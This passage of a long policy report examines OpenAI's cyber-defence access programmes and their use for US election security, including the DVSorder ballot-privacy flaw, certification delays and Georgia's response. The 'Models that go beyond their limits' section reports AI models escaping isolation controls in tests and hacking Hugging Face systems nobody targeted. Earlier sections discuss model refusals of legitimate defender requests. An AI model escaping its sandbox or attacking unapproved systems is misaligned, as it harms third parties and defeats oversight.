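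A manufacturer would still need skilled people to go through a list like that, and their time would probably cost more than the scans. Scanning cost about $37 per application with GPT-5.6 Sol and about $1 with a cheaper model that located more of the flaws to within two lines. The applications were fairly small, at up to about 60,000 lines, and larger ones would presumably cost more to scan.

### Who can use it, and what it cannot see

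A user of Codex Security needs both the source code and the right to examine it. OpenAI's *Introducing the Open-Source Codex Security CLI* describes the command-line version as a tool for code "you own or have permission to assess". Manufacturers meet both conditions, but counties seldom do for the machines they own. A county that learned of a flaw would have to wait for the manufacturer to fix it, and possibly for the new version to pass certification.

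States are in between. A state whose own staff wrote its registration database or lookup site could scan that code. A state that hired a contractor might need the contractor's permission to scan the code and would probably need its help fixing any flaws.

Source code also gives an incomplete picture of a working system. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, gives the example of code that looks dangerous but is harmless because access controls elsewhere block the attack. Sound code can also be vulnerable if an administrator puts it on a server with unsafe settings. The Iranian hackers who downloaded voter records in 2020 exploited a misconfigured website, and a scan of its source code might well have missed the problem. Users can describe a program's setup in the threat model, but if they do not know that a setting is wrong, their description will not reveal the mistake.

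The tool could detect a password left in the code, but not that an administrator uses the same weak password everywhere. It cannot check who has a key to a county's voting machine storage room, or stop an election worker from entering a password on a fake login page after receiving a phishing email. Counties need penetration tests, physical security checks and staff training to address those weaknesses, and many lost these and other kinds of help when CISA cut back.

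## Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak: who gets the stronger models

An election office without source code can do little with Codex Security. Trusted Access for Cyber (TAC) could help it more, because approved defenders can use the less restrictive models on log files and website settings as well as code. Since August 2026 there have been two levels of access, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. They differ greatly in which tasks the models will perform, and OpenAI has not said which level it offered to manufacturers and states.

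### Why ordinary models turn defenders away

Suppose a state learns that the software behind its election results website has a known flaw. To find out whether an attacker could use the flaw, its security staff might ask a model for a working exploit to test on a copy of the site. An attacker might type the same request to get an exploit for the real site, and a model cannot distinguish the two from the request alone. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that attack and defence often rely on "the same underlying knowledge and techniques", according to Security Boulevard's *As Capabilities Advance Quickly OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risk* (2025).

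Two safeguards can stop such a request. Software outside the model screens what users ask and blocks anything that looks dangerous. If the request gets through, the model may still refuse it, because OpenAI trained it to. Both safeguards also stop some requests from honest users. Many defenders faced high refusal rates from the leading companies' models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

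Under TAC, how a request is handled depends partly on who makes it. OpenAI introduced the programme in *Trusted Access for Cyber*, saying it wanted to reduce friction for defenders. It still prohibited them from stealing data, making or deploying malware, and testing systems destructively or without permission.

Axios reported that in April 2026 OpenAI was working to get state governments access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, its security model at the time. Government applicants went through the same vetting as companies. OpenAI was widely releasing a version of its model with strict safeguards and giving approved defenders a more permissive one, while Anthropic had limited Claude Mythos to a few dozen organisations. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, argued that OpenAI's approach would let more organisations, such as local water utilities, use advanced tools.

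### The three levels of May 2026

On 7 May, 20 days before the election plan, OpenAI set out three levels of access in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). Most people had the first, the general model GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards.

Verified defenders could get GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber (TAC), which blocked fewer of their requests. OpenAI intended it for work such as reviewing code, sorting reported vulnerabilities by urgency, analysing malware and checking that a patch works. The safeguards still blocked requests to steal passwords, hide inside a network, deploy malware or attack other people's systems.

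The most permissive level was a separate model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, for penetration tests and other authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems. OpenAI trained it mainly to refuse fewer of these requests and did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. In OpenAI's own comparison, GPT-5.5 with TAC built a demonstration of a published flaw for controlled testing but refused to try it on a live website, which GPT-5.5-Cyber agreed to do.

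OpenAI recommended the middle level for most defenders and limited GPT-5.5-Cyber to a preview for those who protect critical infrastructure. Election systems have officially been critical infrastructure since 2017, so a manufacturer or a state election office could have argued that it qualified. The election plan mentioned only "Trusted Access for Cyber", a name that covered both levels.

### Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red

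OpenAI reorganised the programme on 10 August, as described in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders OpenAI's general models without the outside screening of security requests. Daybreak Red gives them models trained specifically for security work, which at that point meant the new GPT-5.6-Cyber. Defenders need separate approval for Red, according to OpenAI's developer page *Daybreak Red*.

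OpenAI also published a test of how often its models respond to advanced security requests, such as combining several flaws into one attack or getting around a login.

| Model and access | Share of advanced requests answered |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, the earlier specialised model | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

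Blue access made almost no difference in this test. It removes the screening around GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model still refuses because of its training. For GPT-5.6-Cyber, OpenAI changed the training, partly because security researchers had complained that GPT-5.5-Cyber kept refusing them.

The figures do not show how useful Blue is for everyday defensive work such as code review. OpenAI built the test around the kind of requests it created Red to handle, and it published no comparable figures for everyday work. It also did not say how many requests it used or how it chose them. The test measured whether a model would answer, not whether the answer was correct.

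In another test from the same announcement, the more permissive model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, scored below GPT-5.6 Sol at finding vulnerabilities and writing them up. OpenAI attributed the lower score to shorter, less detailed reports. A manufacturer whose developers must fix the flaws needs clear reports, so Blue might suit it better for much of the work.

A state that wants to replace the penetration tests it used to get from CISA would probably need Red. OpenAI said GPT-5.6 Sol can refuse some requests even without the outside screening, and gave penetration testing of live systems as an example. With Blue alone, a state could get help investigating suspicious activity or checking a patch, but would probably still need people, or a more permissive model, to try breaking in.

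The "special access" that OpenAI offered in its October election update could mean either level. Blue is more likely, because OpenAI recommends it as the starting point for most defenders. If OpenAI meant Blue, the free offer would not have replaced one of the main services that states had lost.

The difference between the levels has since grown. On 5 November, two days after the midterms, OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber, at first for a limited number of Red customers. OpenAI said the new model outperformed its general model, GPT-6 Astra, on most security tasks even when Astra did not refuse, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (2026). Defenders with the highest level of access, who in May had mainly gained a model that refused less, were by November also getting a more capable one.

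OpenAI said GPT-6 had found at least 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, and that its developers had patched them. Election offices get such fixes when they update their browsers, whether or not they have joined Daybreak.

### What users must agree to

Applicants have to prove their identity, describe their professional use of the models, and make legal attestations, which are formal statements that OpenAI can hold them to. OpenAI restricts approved users to agreed uses and monitors what they do.

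OpenAI tightened its account security rules in 2026. From 1 June, individuals using the most permissive models had to turn on stronger protection against phishing. An organisation could instead attest that its login system resisted phishing. From 1 September, everyone with an individual Daybreak account needed a hardware security key, a small device that proves the person logging in is the account's owner. In November, OpenAI announced further identity and account checks for GPT-6 Cyber. The new model also checks in with OpenAI more often when a user makes a high-risk request.

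An election office can easily obtain a security key, but it could have more trouble showing that it is allowed to test a system. A county may own its network while a contractor owns the software on it and another company hosts the website. OpenAI allows only authorised work, so the county might need permission from both companies before asking a model to probe the site.

OpenAI also advises users to run security work in an environment isolated from sensitive live systems and the open internet, and to test that isolation regularly. It recommends specifying which systems the model may access and having someone monitor what it does. For a voter registration database, isolation would mean making a separate copy, preferably with invented voters. A state technology department could probably manage this, but many counties would need help.

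### The $1 billion subsidy and the help for water utilities

By September OpenAI had approved 2,000 organisations and workspaces for Daybreak, including security companies, defence organisations and law enforcement bodies. On 3 September it committed $1 billion to bring in defenders with less money. None of it was for wages, so a county could not use it to hire a security specialist. OpenAI wanted recipients to use the subsidised access within six months, starting in the United States.

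OpenAI gave priority to water and electricity suppliers, state and local governments, smaller banks, nonprofits and open-source software maintainers. It did not mention election offices, which were presumably eligible as part of state and local government. But a county that received the subsidy did not have to use any of it on election systems, and its IT staff might reasonably start with emergency services or payroll.

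Water utilities received more direct help. In July, attackers with suspected links to Iran struck drinking water and wastewater utilities in at least 12 states, Cybersecurity Dive reported. In many cases they locked operators out of their own networks, and some places temporarily lost their water supply. OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free credits, Daybreak access and technical assistance. The company said teams used this help to review code and system settings, develop patches and confirm that the repairs worked, while keeping the water systems running.

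OpenAI's offer to water utilities is the closest example of what similar support could do for election offices. Like election offices, water utilities tend to have old equipment and few security staff, and they face attackers linked to foreign governments. OpenAI did not say how many utilities accepted or how many flaws they repaired, so its account shows only that some public bodies could use the tools in an emergency. They also had help from OpenAI's technical staff, which neither of the company's election announcements promised.

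OpenAI has published a usage figure for NATO but no comparable figure for election offices or voting system manufacturers. Its *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, from 17 November, reported that NATO had used up to 300 billion tokens a month (tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes). This figure doesn't measure how much safer NATO's networks became.

### The MS-ISAC pilot

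Alongside the subsidy, OpenAI announced a pilot with MS-ISAC, a centre for sharing security warnings among state and local governments. An initial group of public bodies and water systems would receive Daybreak access, training and hands-on help. They would learn to check which findings were real, decide which mattered most and organise the repairs. The Center for Internet Security (2026), which runs MS-ISAC, wanted participants of different sizes and from different regions, and planned to publish guidance based on what they learned.

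The pilot addresses a weakness of offering access alone by giving participants someone to help them interpret the results. Neither OpenAI nor the Center for Internet Security mentioned election offices when they announced it. Some counties in the pilot might run elections, but the organisers did not promise to examine voter databases or election results websites.

Cybersecurity Dive reported that the pilot would last six months. If it began soon after the announcement, it would end around March 2027, too late for its final guidance to help anyone prepare for the 2026 midterms. Election offices could use that guidance for later elections if it covered the systems they run.

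### What a county without security staff could do

In a 2024 survey of local governments, 80 percent of respondents had fewer than five dedicated security employees, according to StateScoop's *Center for Internet Security launches AI cyber defense pilot* (2026). Tyler Scarlotta, who manages member programmes at the Center for Internet Security, said that a county office may have one person for all its IT or security work. That person would have little time even to write down the county's security practices.

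With Blue access, this employee could ask a model to review a server's logs after a warning, or to rank a long list of missing updates by urgency. The model could also compare a website's settings with security guidance, which might have caught the misconfiguration that Iranian hackers exploited in 2020. The employee would still have to judge whether the model's answer was right, then either make the change without breaking the site or persuade the contractor to make it.

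Special access might add little to some of these tasks. In OpenAI's May comparison, ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write attack code but offered to help find outdated software and search logs for signs of an attack. A county that needed only this help could start with an ordinary account. It would mainly lack time and expertise, and Daybreak would not fix that. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* similarly noted that, for critical services in general, access and training do not solve decades-old problems and that many organisations need more workers who understand their systems.

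Most small counties would probably benefit more if someone else used the models for them. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a partner programme, expanded in August, that brings its security models into other companies' products and services. The partners include IBM, Cisco and CrowdStrike, and by September they were announcing more than 35 products and services based on the models. A county that already pays one of these firms to watch its network could benefit without applying to Daybreak, though it might not get the price or terms that OpenAI offered election authorities.

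OpenAI's April action plan had suggested reaching municipalities through managed security providers, firms that run security for many clients. TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders* noted that this leaves more of the oversight to those firms. Providers often have remote access to their clients' computers, so an attacker who broke into one might reach several counties at once. A state election office that ran checks for all its counties would avoid adding another company but would need enough staff.

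### Misuse by approved users

An approved user could turn dishonest, or someone could steal an honest user's account. A stolen Red account would be especially useful to an attacker, because GPT-5.6-Cyber answered nearly every advanced request in OpenAI's test. On its application page, *Request Daybreak Access*, OpenAI acknowledges that its checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse" but argues that they meaningfully reduce the risk when combined with its other safeguards.

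OpenAI's main argument for taking the risk is that attackers will soon have similar tools anyway. In its April action plan, OpenAI said the most advanced hacking abilities were unlikely to remain limited to a few actors. Since August it has described the present as a "defender's window", a short period in which defenders can repair flaws before powerful attack tools become widespread. Open-weight models are also improving quickly, and people can download them and run them on their own computers, where a developer's account checks cannot prevent misuse.

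This is a good argument for giving the models to defenders who can act on the findings quickly. It is weaker for voting equipment, where repairs take longer to reach the machines. A manufacturer could find a flaw during the window and still have vulnerable machines in use after it closes. But refusing the manufacturer access would not make those machines safer, so the delay is mainly a reason to start early.

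The day after its October election update, OpenAI published a policy blueprint, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. It proposes that governments require AI developers, companies that host or offer models, and users to secure the systems they control. It also calls for investment in cybersecurity and action on older problems, including insecure software, weak access controls and underfunded maintenance. OpenAI thus acknowledged that access to its models would not be enough. Without that investment, a small election office would struggle to meet a legal duty to secure its systems.

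### Dependence on one supplier

An election office that relies on Daybreak depends on OpenAI's decisions about who qualifies, which models they get and what they pay. OpenAI has not said how long free election access will last, so an office could train its only IT employee on the tools and then be unable to afford them in the next election year.

OpenAI's September discount for governments reduces this risk because it is part of a multi-year agreement. The company also published the design of its system for finding and repairing flaws so that other defenders could adapt it. A large state might be able to build something similar with another company's model, but a small county almost certainly could not.

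Competitors offer some protection too. In June, Anthropic invited states and other government agencies to join a cyber defence group and test Mythos, according to GovTech's *Anthropic Offers States $100K in Credits to Test Mythos* (2026). Anthropic capped the group at 100 members, which left room for every state but not for most counties. A state with access to both companies' models could compare their findings and would have an alternative if either company changed its terms.

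In late October OpenAI began telling Daybreak Blue members that it would use data from sessions on personal accounts to improve its models, even if they had opted out of sharing. Some security researchers feared that OpenAI would train competing products on their work. Fouad Matin, a safety lead at OpenAI, told CyberScoop that members could still opt out of training and that the company would use the data only to prevent abuse.

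For a manufacturer, that data could include unrepaired flaws in voting equipment, which some companies had already stopped sharing with CISA. The notice concerned personal accounts, so it may not have affected a manufacturer with a company account. Even so, a manufacturer would want a contract specifying who at OpenAI could see its findings and how long OpenAI would keep them.

### Models that go beyond their limits

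An honest user with a secure account could still lose control of the model. In July 2026, during internal security tests with reduced safeguards, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform that nobody had instructed them to target.

The Straits Times noted in its report on the subsidy, *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026), that the incident had increased scrutiny of the company. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the company had underestimated its models' real-world hacking abilities and was strengthening its safety requirements. OpenAI said that GPT-5.6-Cyber had played no part in the break-in. That is only mildly reassuring, because the model is built on GPT-5.6 Sol, and CyberScoop reported that OpenAI's 5.6 models had been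 involved in a series of unauthorised hacks.

OpenAI's more practical response was to change how defenders use the models. In August it began encouraging Daybreak customers to use a mode in which a separate check reviews risky actions before the model carries them out. It also trained GPT-6 Cyber on a simulation of the Hugging Face incident to teach the model to stay within the systems a user had approved. OpenAI said the new model did this better in its own tests.

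An election office has particular reason to be careful, because a model that changed a live voter database by mistake could cause problems for voters at the polls. Even if the model changed nothing, unauthorised access shortly before an election could look like a foreign attack, and officials would have to explain it to a public that already doubts the system. An office could avoid most of this danger by using the model only on an isolated copy, as OpenAI advises. But the copy would have to match the live system closely, because the test would miss a wrong setting that exists only on the live server.

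## From finding a flaw to fixing it in voting equipment

When a manufacturer finds a flaw in its voting equipment, with Codex Security or in some other way, most states need the corrected version to be federally certified before counties can use it. For certification, an independent laboratory must test the new version and the Election Assistance Commission (EAC) must approve it. The state may then have to approve it too, and someone has to install it on every machine. In 2022, researchers reported a flaw to Dominion Voting Systems, now Liberty Vote, and Georgia was still using the unrepaired software as the 2026 midterms approached.

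### Reporting the flaw

Many counties publish an electronic record of every ballot, without voters' names, so that anyone can check the results. Dominion's polling-place scanners give each ballot a number meant to hide the order in which people voted. In July 2022 researchers at the University of Michigan and Auburn University found that the numbers were predictable. Anyone could use them to put the ballots back in order and then, with other records, perhaps work out who had cast which one. The flaw, which the researchers named DVSorder, does not let anyone change a vote.

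Crimmins, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) recount in *DVSorder* that getting the flaw fixed was slow from the start. They first asked CISA for help, which had helped researchers report flaws in election equipment twice before. CISA declined on 22 July and advised them to contact Dominion directly. Dominion had recently brought several high-profile defamation lawsuits, so the researchers sought legal advice and did not report the flaw until 22 August. The company acknowledged their letter a week later but did not discuss the flaw with them any further.

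The researchers also wanted to warn election offices, which could protect voters immediately by withholding the ballot records or removing the numbers. But nobody could give them a full list of the offices that used the scanners. The EAC did not have one, because some states do not require its certification. CISA offered to put the researchers in touch with state officials, and 17 days later sent them a link to a public contact page. On 10 October they wrote to the election directors of 21 states, and made the flaw public four days later.

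Dominion and the U.S. Election Assistance Commission (EAC) had sent their own notices by then, which probably added to the confusion. Dominion's first notice did not mention the flaw. Its second reported a researcher's claim without confirming it and seemed to suggest that only one series of products was affected. The *EAC vulnerability Advisory* (2022) was clearer about the danger, but it told offices to ask Dominion whether their equipment was affected and what they could do about it.

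In its *DVSorder Letters* (2023), the San Francisco Elections Commission complained that Dominion, the EAC, CISA and the state had known about the flaw well before the November 2022 election, and that none had told the city. San Francisco began publishing vulnerable records on election day. In its March 2024 primary, it removed the number from one part of the records but left copies elsewhere, so the records were still vulnerable.

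A manufacturer that finds a flaw in its own code can skip much of this. It can start on a repair the same day, and it knows who its customers are. It also decides how much to tell them, which may be very little, as Dominion's notices show.

### Laboratory tests and federal approval

Dominion wrote a fix, and the new version entered federal certification on 4 October 2022, 43 days after the researchers' report. An accredited laboratory then had to test it. Before the EAC grants final approval, the laboratory must hand over the source code, the finished program and file signatures (digital fingerprints that can later show whether a machine is running the approved version).

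The EAC certified the update on 16 March 2023. That was 163 days after Dominion submitted it and 206 days after the researchers reported the flaw.

Dominion could have tried the EAC's rapid review for minor changes. Instead, according to Crimmins and colleagues, the company put the repair into a major update, Democracy Suite 5.17, which needed a long review. Dominion may have done this because every separate release can mean another round of state approvals and installation. As a result, voters had to wait for the repair until the whole update passed.

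The quick route covers changes that the U.S. Election Assistance Commission (EAC) considers too small to need full testing. *NOC 19-01* (2025), an EAC notice to manufacturers, explains that the agency allows small software changes this way because cyber threats evolve quickly. A copy of the EAC's laboratory manual in *Election Code Voting Systems* (2023) gives security patches as an example of what change orders can cover.

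Even a very small change needs approval. The manufacturer Clear Ballot asked to use a newer Dell server because Dell had stopped making the old model, and the U.S. Election Assistance Commission approved the request in May 2023. A one-line repair to a program might also count as minor. A repair that changes how a scanner stores its records would be harder to justify as minor, and the manufacturer may not know which approval process will apply until it has written the fix.

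Certifying a completely new system takes far longer. Stella (2026) reports in *Despite Trump’s efforts to kneecap it, a key federal election agency* that the EAC certified an open-source voting system from VotingWorks in mid-September 2026, after nearly two years.

By then the EAC had no commissioners. On 9 July President Trump fired two commissioners and a third resigned, according to Roll Call's *After Thursday night firings, election commission has no members* (2026). The staff could still certify voting systems, but nobody could change the certification requirements or make new policy. If AI tools had found many flaws at once that summer, the agency would have had to handle them under its existing rules.

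There are good reasons to require independent tests, even for urgent repairs. A hurried patch could make a scanner miscount, and a manufacturer that could change voting software without outside review would attract attackers. But certification is a poor way to find security flaws. DVSorder remained in at least 11 versions of three Dominion products, which federal and state regulators had repeatedly certified. Routine tests would not reveal the flaw, because predictable numbers cause no errors while a scanner is running. A tool that reads the source code might find it, because programmers have known for decades that the method Dominion used to generate the numbers was insecure.

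### State approval and installation

Federal certification allows a state to use an update but doesn't require it to. In Georgia, the secretary of state must also certify the new version. Technicians then have to install it on tens of thousands of touchscreens and thousands of scanners. Officials have estimated that the installation would cost $15 million.

Before each election, officials also run ballots with known votes through the machines and check the totals. This test can show that an update has broken the count, but not whether it has fixed a flaw like DVSorder, which never affected the count.

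Other states had an easier job. Michigan had finished installing Dominion's update by the time Crimmins and colleagues published their paper in 2024. Only six Minnesota counties used the affected scanners, and none had used the feature that produces the records, according to the Minnesota Secretary of State's *Office statement on additional steps to protect ballot privacy*. Minnesota later changed its law to let local offices withhold records that might reveal how someone voted.

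Gibson (2026) reported for Axios, in *The real election tech vulnerabilities in 2026*, that no central database tracks which updates each jurisdiction has installed, so nobody can say how many are still exposed. Even Dominion's update may not fully fix the flaw. Its manual advises officials to remove the ballot numbers before sharing the records, which would be unnecessary if the new numbers were safe.

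Counties can also fall behind on updates to the ordinary commercial software in voting systems. Defense One (2026) reported that researchers from a group called Mojave found at least 12 major vulnerabilities in commercial software on a voting system from Puerto Rico and exploited five of them. A better tool for finding flaws would have made little difference, because the flaws were already known and fixes existed, in some cases well before Puerto Rico used the system in an election.

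### What could fit before the midterms

OpenAI published its plan on 27 May, 160 days before the midterms, but manufacturers had less time than that to change voting equipment. States had to send ballots to military and overseas voters by 19 September, 115 days after the plan came out. By that point in an election, officials have designed the ballots and prepared the files that tell each machine how to read them, and a new software version could force them to redo some of that work.

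At the pace of the DVSorder fix, a manufacturer that learned of a flaw on 27 May would have submitted its fix on 9 July and received federal approval on 19 December. Even if it had submitted a finished fix on 27 May, a review of the same length, 163 days, would have ended on 6 November, three days after the election.

DVSorder is only one case, and the major update slowed its fix. OpenAI had already made its offer to manufacturers when it announced the plan, so a company could have started a little sooner. A small patch would have had a better chance through the quick route. If the manufacturer had taken 43 days to write it, 72 days would have remained for federal review, state approval, installation and testing before the overseas deadline. A state with a few hundred machines and a cooperative approval office might have finished in that time.

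| Kind of fix | What has to happen first | Chance of fitting between 27 May and 3 November |
|---|---|---|
| Change of procedure, such as withholding certain records | The state instructs its counties | Good, even in the autumn |
| Repair to a website or other system that needs no certification | The developer tests and releases it | Good, if the developer responds |
| Minor patch to certified equipment | Quick EAC review, any state approval, installation and testing | Possible with an early start and few machines |
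| Repair inside a major update | Full laboratory testing and EAC review, then the same state and county steps | Very poor |
| Replacement of the whole system | Certification if the system is new, then purchase, installation and training | None |

NPR reported on 29 October that experts had used AI to find a bug in a logistics system used by an organisation that provides election information. This case belongs in the second row. Such a system does not count votes, so its maintainers can fix it without waiting for a laboratory or the EAC. The same is true of most election websites. Before an election, AI tools could therefore help most with the systems around the voting equipment.

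### Georgia and the secret ballot

Georgia had not installed the available repair for the DVSorder flaw. In the summer of 2026, Max Springer, an AI researcher at Princeton University, gave a publicly available AI coding agent the research on DVSorder and asked whether the flaw could be used in the state. Within a few hours, and for $20, he had a program that worked on the ballot records from Georgia's May primary.

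In *An Algorithmic Failure Beneath the Secret Ballot*, Springer (2026) reported that he could recover the voting order in 114 of the 139 counties he examined. This covered 1.52 million ballots, or 98.9 percent of those cast in person in the 114 counties. Using only two kinds of public record, he could link about 1 percent of early in-person voters to a ballot with certainty. He then obtained more detailed records for Heard County and one busy voting site in Cherokee County, and matched most of the early voters there to specific ballots. The *Atlanta Journal-Constitution* put the total at more than 2,200 people.

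The agent did the programming, which Springer thinks would previously have taken a trained person weeks or months. He says he is not a security researcher, and he did not discover a new flaw or touch a voting machine. The agent never refused or raised a concern. Perhaps the task looked more like data analysis than hacking, which would make it hard for a developer's safeguards to detect.

The matches between voters and ballots are less certain than the recovered ballot order. Gabriel Sterling, special projects director for Georgia's secretary of state, said that pairing a voter with a ballot involved a fair amount of guesswork. A reader of Springer's post pointed out that people do not always scan their ballots in the order they checked in, and that if one person leaves without voting, every later match could be wrong. Springer could not test his results without asking people how they had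 voted. However, a likely match may be enough for someone who wants to intimidate voters.

Georgia had known about the flaw since 2022 and had repeatedly put off the repair. In 2023 officials said they could not practically update the software before the 2024 presidential election, although they approved tests in several counties. In 2025 the secretary of state's office offered a $15 million software patch, but the legislature did not fund it. The legislature provided no money in 2026 either, and this time the office had not asked for any (Groves, 2026, *Georgia passed on election upgrades. A Princeton researcher exploited weakness in system*).

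In August a Republican member of the State Election Board, Salleigh Grubbs, proposed a rule requiring the secretary of state to install the update by 15 September. Charlene McGowan, general counsel for the secretary's office, replied that officials were already building the ballots and would finish preparing the election before the rule could take effect. The office also said that the state had not certified the update and that installing it would take months. The board rejected the rule. Some members doubted they had the power to order this, and the Georgia Supreme Court had ruled the year before that the board had exceeded its authority.

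McGowan was probably right that by August it was too late. But the state was largely responsible for the shortage of time, because the EAC had certified the update more than three years earlier.

The state changed its procedures instead. In July the secretary of state's office told counties to remove some of the data that Springer had used. Brumback (2026), in the 13 September Associated Press report *The secret ballot has been an article of faith in US elections*, writes that counties later had to pass requests for certain records to the state, which would black out the revealing information and withhold some documents entirely. The office was also working with a vendor to scramble the order of the ballot records before publication, a step that J. Alex Halderman, a Michigan computer scientist who helped discover the flaw, said would be necessary.

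These measures should make it much harder for the public to misuse the records, but the scanners still record the information. Marilyn Marks of the Coalition for Good Governance, an election security group, objected that insiders and vendors would still have access to it. She suggested that voters put their ballots in locked boxes, so that officials could shuffle the ballots and scan them at a central office. That would have needed no new software, but a few weeks before an election, it would have changed how the whole state counted in-person votes.

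Sterling also questioned how useful the flaw would be. He said that anyone who wanted to buy or coerce votes could do so more easily with mail ballots, and that campaigns could probably reach likely supporters more cheaply in other ways. Sara Tindall Ghazal, who voted against the proposed rule, found the delay "intensely frustrating" but pointed out that revealing how someone voted is a felony. The law may deter a campaign or an employer, but it is less likely to deter a foreign government or an abusive husband who only wants to know how his wife voted.

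### Whether more findings help when repairs are slow

Springer's experiment gives some support to people who worry that flaws will be found faster than anyone can repair them. The research he gave the agent had been public for almost four years. In 2022 only someone with the right skills could have turned it into a working program, which gave slow election offices some protection. Now an attacker may need only a published description. Springer thinks researchers must reconsider how they disclose vulnerabilities.

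A repair can also put places that don't install it at greater risk, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed, then look for machines that still run the old one. And if a manufacturer finds 50 flaws but can get only a few repairs certified before an election, it must keep the rest secret for months.

OpenAI, by contrast, argues for Daybreak on the grounds that attackers will soon have the tools to find the flaws anyway. Whelan considers cyberattacks on elections "only a matter of when, not if". The DVSorder flaw supports OpenAI's argument, because its discoverers used only public information and feared that somebody else had already found it.

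The argument is weaker for flaws visible only in a manufacturer's source code, because they are harder for outsiders to find. But election software does leak. After the 2020 election, local officials in Georgia let technicians hired by Trump's allies copy the state's election software. People who obtain a copy can search it for weaknesses for as long as Georgia keeps using the software.

Secrecy has not sped up repairs in Georgia, either. Halderman and Drew Springall of Auburn University wrote a 96-page report on the state's touchscreen voting machines. When a federal court allowed its release two years later, the state had still not updated the machines.

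The danger comes mainly from publishing details before election offices can protect themselves, so disclosure needs care, but the code should still be examined. A manufacturer that searches its own code privately gains time without helping attackers, unless the findings leak. It should then tell its customers what they can do until a fix is ready. With DVSorder, withholding a few records would have protected most voters long before the patch arrived, if the right people had known to do it.

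Some officials also fear that news of a flaw will feed conspiracy theories. The DVSorder researchers shared that worry because false claims about Dominion were already widespread. They stressed in public that the flaw affected privacy and could not directly change votes. Researchers at the University of Washington later found that nearly every widely shared post about the flaw described it the same way, and that conspiracy theories citing it gained little traction. A flaw that could alter a count might not be received the same way, even if it were disclosed as carefully.

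### What paper ballots and audits can do

Paper ballots are the main protection against a flaw that could alter the count. If an attacker makes a scanner report the wrong totals, the ballots still show how people voted. Officials can discover the error by checking enough ballots by hand, even if nobody knows the flaw exists.

A risk-limiting audit can check an election result without counting every ballot. Officials choose ballots at random, read them by hand and compare them with the reported result. They keep checking ballots until the sample supports the result strongly enough or they have counted them all. A close election needs a larger sample because a smaller error could change the winner. The method limits the chance that a wrong result will stand, as long as officials have kept the ballots safe and can account for all of them.

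Electronic images of the ballots cannot replace the paper ballots in an audit, because someone who has taken control of a scanner might alter the images too. Louisiana cannot run such an audit on its election-day votes because it uses paperless machines. Gibson describes it as the last state to use them statewide. The state expected to award a contract for new equipment at the end of 2026.

Touchscreens that print ballots are a more common weakness. If a hacked machine prints the wrong candidate and the voter does not notice, an audit will confirm the wrong vote. Studies have found that voters often miss such mistakes. About 23 percent of registered voters, including all of those in Georgia, live in places where everyone who votes in person uses these machines.

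Princeton CITP's *Georgia still using tragicomically insecure voting system* therefore recommended that Georgians mark their ballots by hand. Every county already owned scanners that could count hand-marked ballots, so the state could have switched without waiting for a software update. Hand-marking would protect voters from a hacked touchscreen but not from DVSorder, because the scanners would number those ballots too.

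When Georgia officials defended the system in August, McGowan cited several audits that had confirmed its results. Those audits are good evidence that the machines counted correctly, and neither Springer nor the DVSorder researchers claimed otherwise. But the audits cannot show whether someone has worked out how a particular person voted. Unlike a wrong total, which officials can correct after an audit, a revealed vote cannot be made secret again. Records that counties have already published will remain vulnerable even after Georgia installs the update, since other people may have kept copies.

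## What OpenAI's reports show about state-backed influence operations

Influence operations don't rely on hacking voting machines. Some of the people who run them write their posts with ChatGPT, so OpenAI can see part of their work that election offices cannot. In its May election plan, OpenAI promised to keep publishing reports on this misuse, as it had since February 2024. By early December 2026, no report had surfaced of an influence operation aimed at the midterms. Many of the operations OpenAI had described reached almost nobody.

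### How investigators build a case

OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team looks for misuse that the company's other safeguards miss. Two of its members, Ben Nimmo and Albert Zhang, described the work at an event in June, and OpenAI (2026) published a transcript.

Investigators can rarely recognise an influence operation from a single request. An American who asks ChatGPT for a post supporting a candidate and puts it on their own account has done nothing wrong. Someone working for Chinese law enforcement might ask for the same post and publish it through a fake American account. Investigators therefore look at how people behave rather than what they think.

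AI agents do much of the initial searching. They look for suspicious combinations, such as users who write prompts in Chinese during Beijing office hours but ask for English posts about American politics. Zhang said he might come in to work and find five possible cases. An investigator then has to consider innocent explanations, especially that someone is commenting on their own country for their own reasons. Before acting, the investigator presents the evidence to colleagues and gets internal approval. The team drops some cases partway through.

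When OpenAI bans a group of accounts, it usually states how sure it is about where they came from. It may conclude that accounts "very likely" originated in Russia without being able to name the organisation behind them. Its investigators also search social media and news sites for text the accounts generated, to find out who posted it and whether anyone noticed. Publishing the findings makes it harder for the operators to stay hidden and lets other companies act. Nimmo said that one network, which used OpenAI's models to write for what looked like hundreds of social media accounts, went offline for about ten weeks after a ban in 2024.

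OpenAI rates each operation's reach on the Breakout Scale, which Nimmo devised before he joined the company and the Brookings Institution published.

| Category | How far the operation spread | Example from OpenAI's reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One platform, with no sign that outsiders picked it up | Fake accounts criticising US tariffs, June 2026 |
| 2 | Several platforms, but little evidence that real people shared it | Public posts of a network that included "Focus Lens News" |
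| 3 | Several platforms, with some real audience | A fake think tank promoted from Russia, August 2026 |
| 4 | Mainstream news outlets | Articles by an invented scholar in African media, February 2026 |
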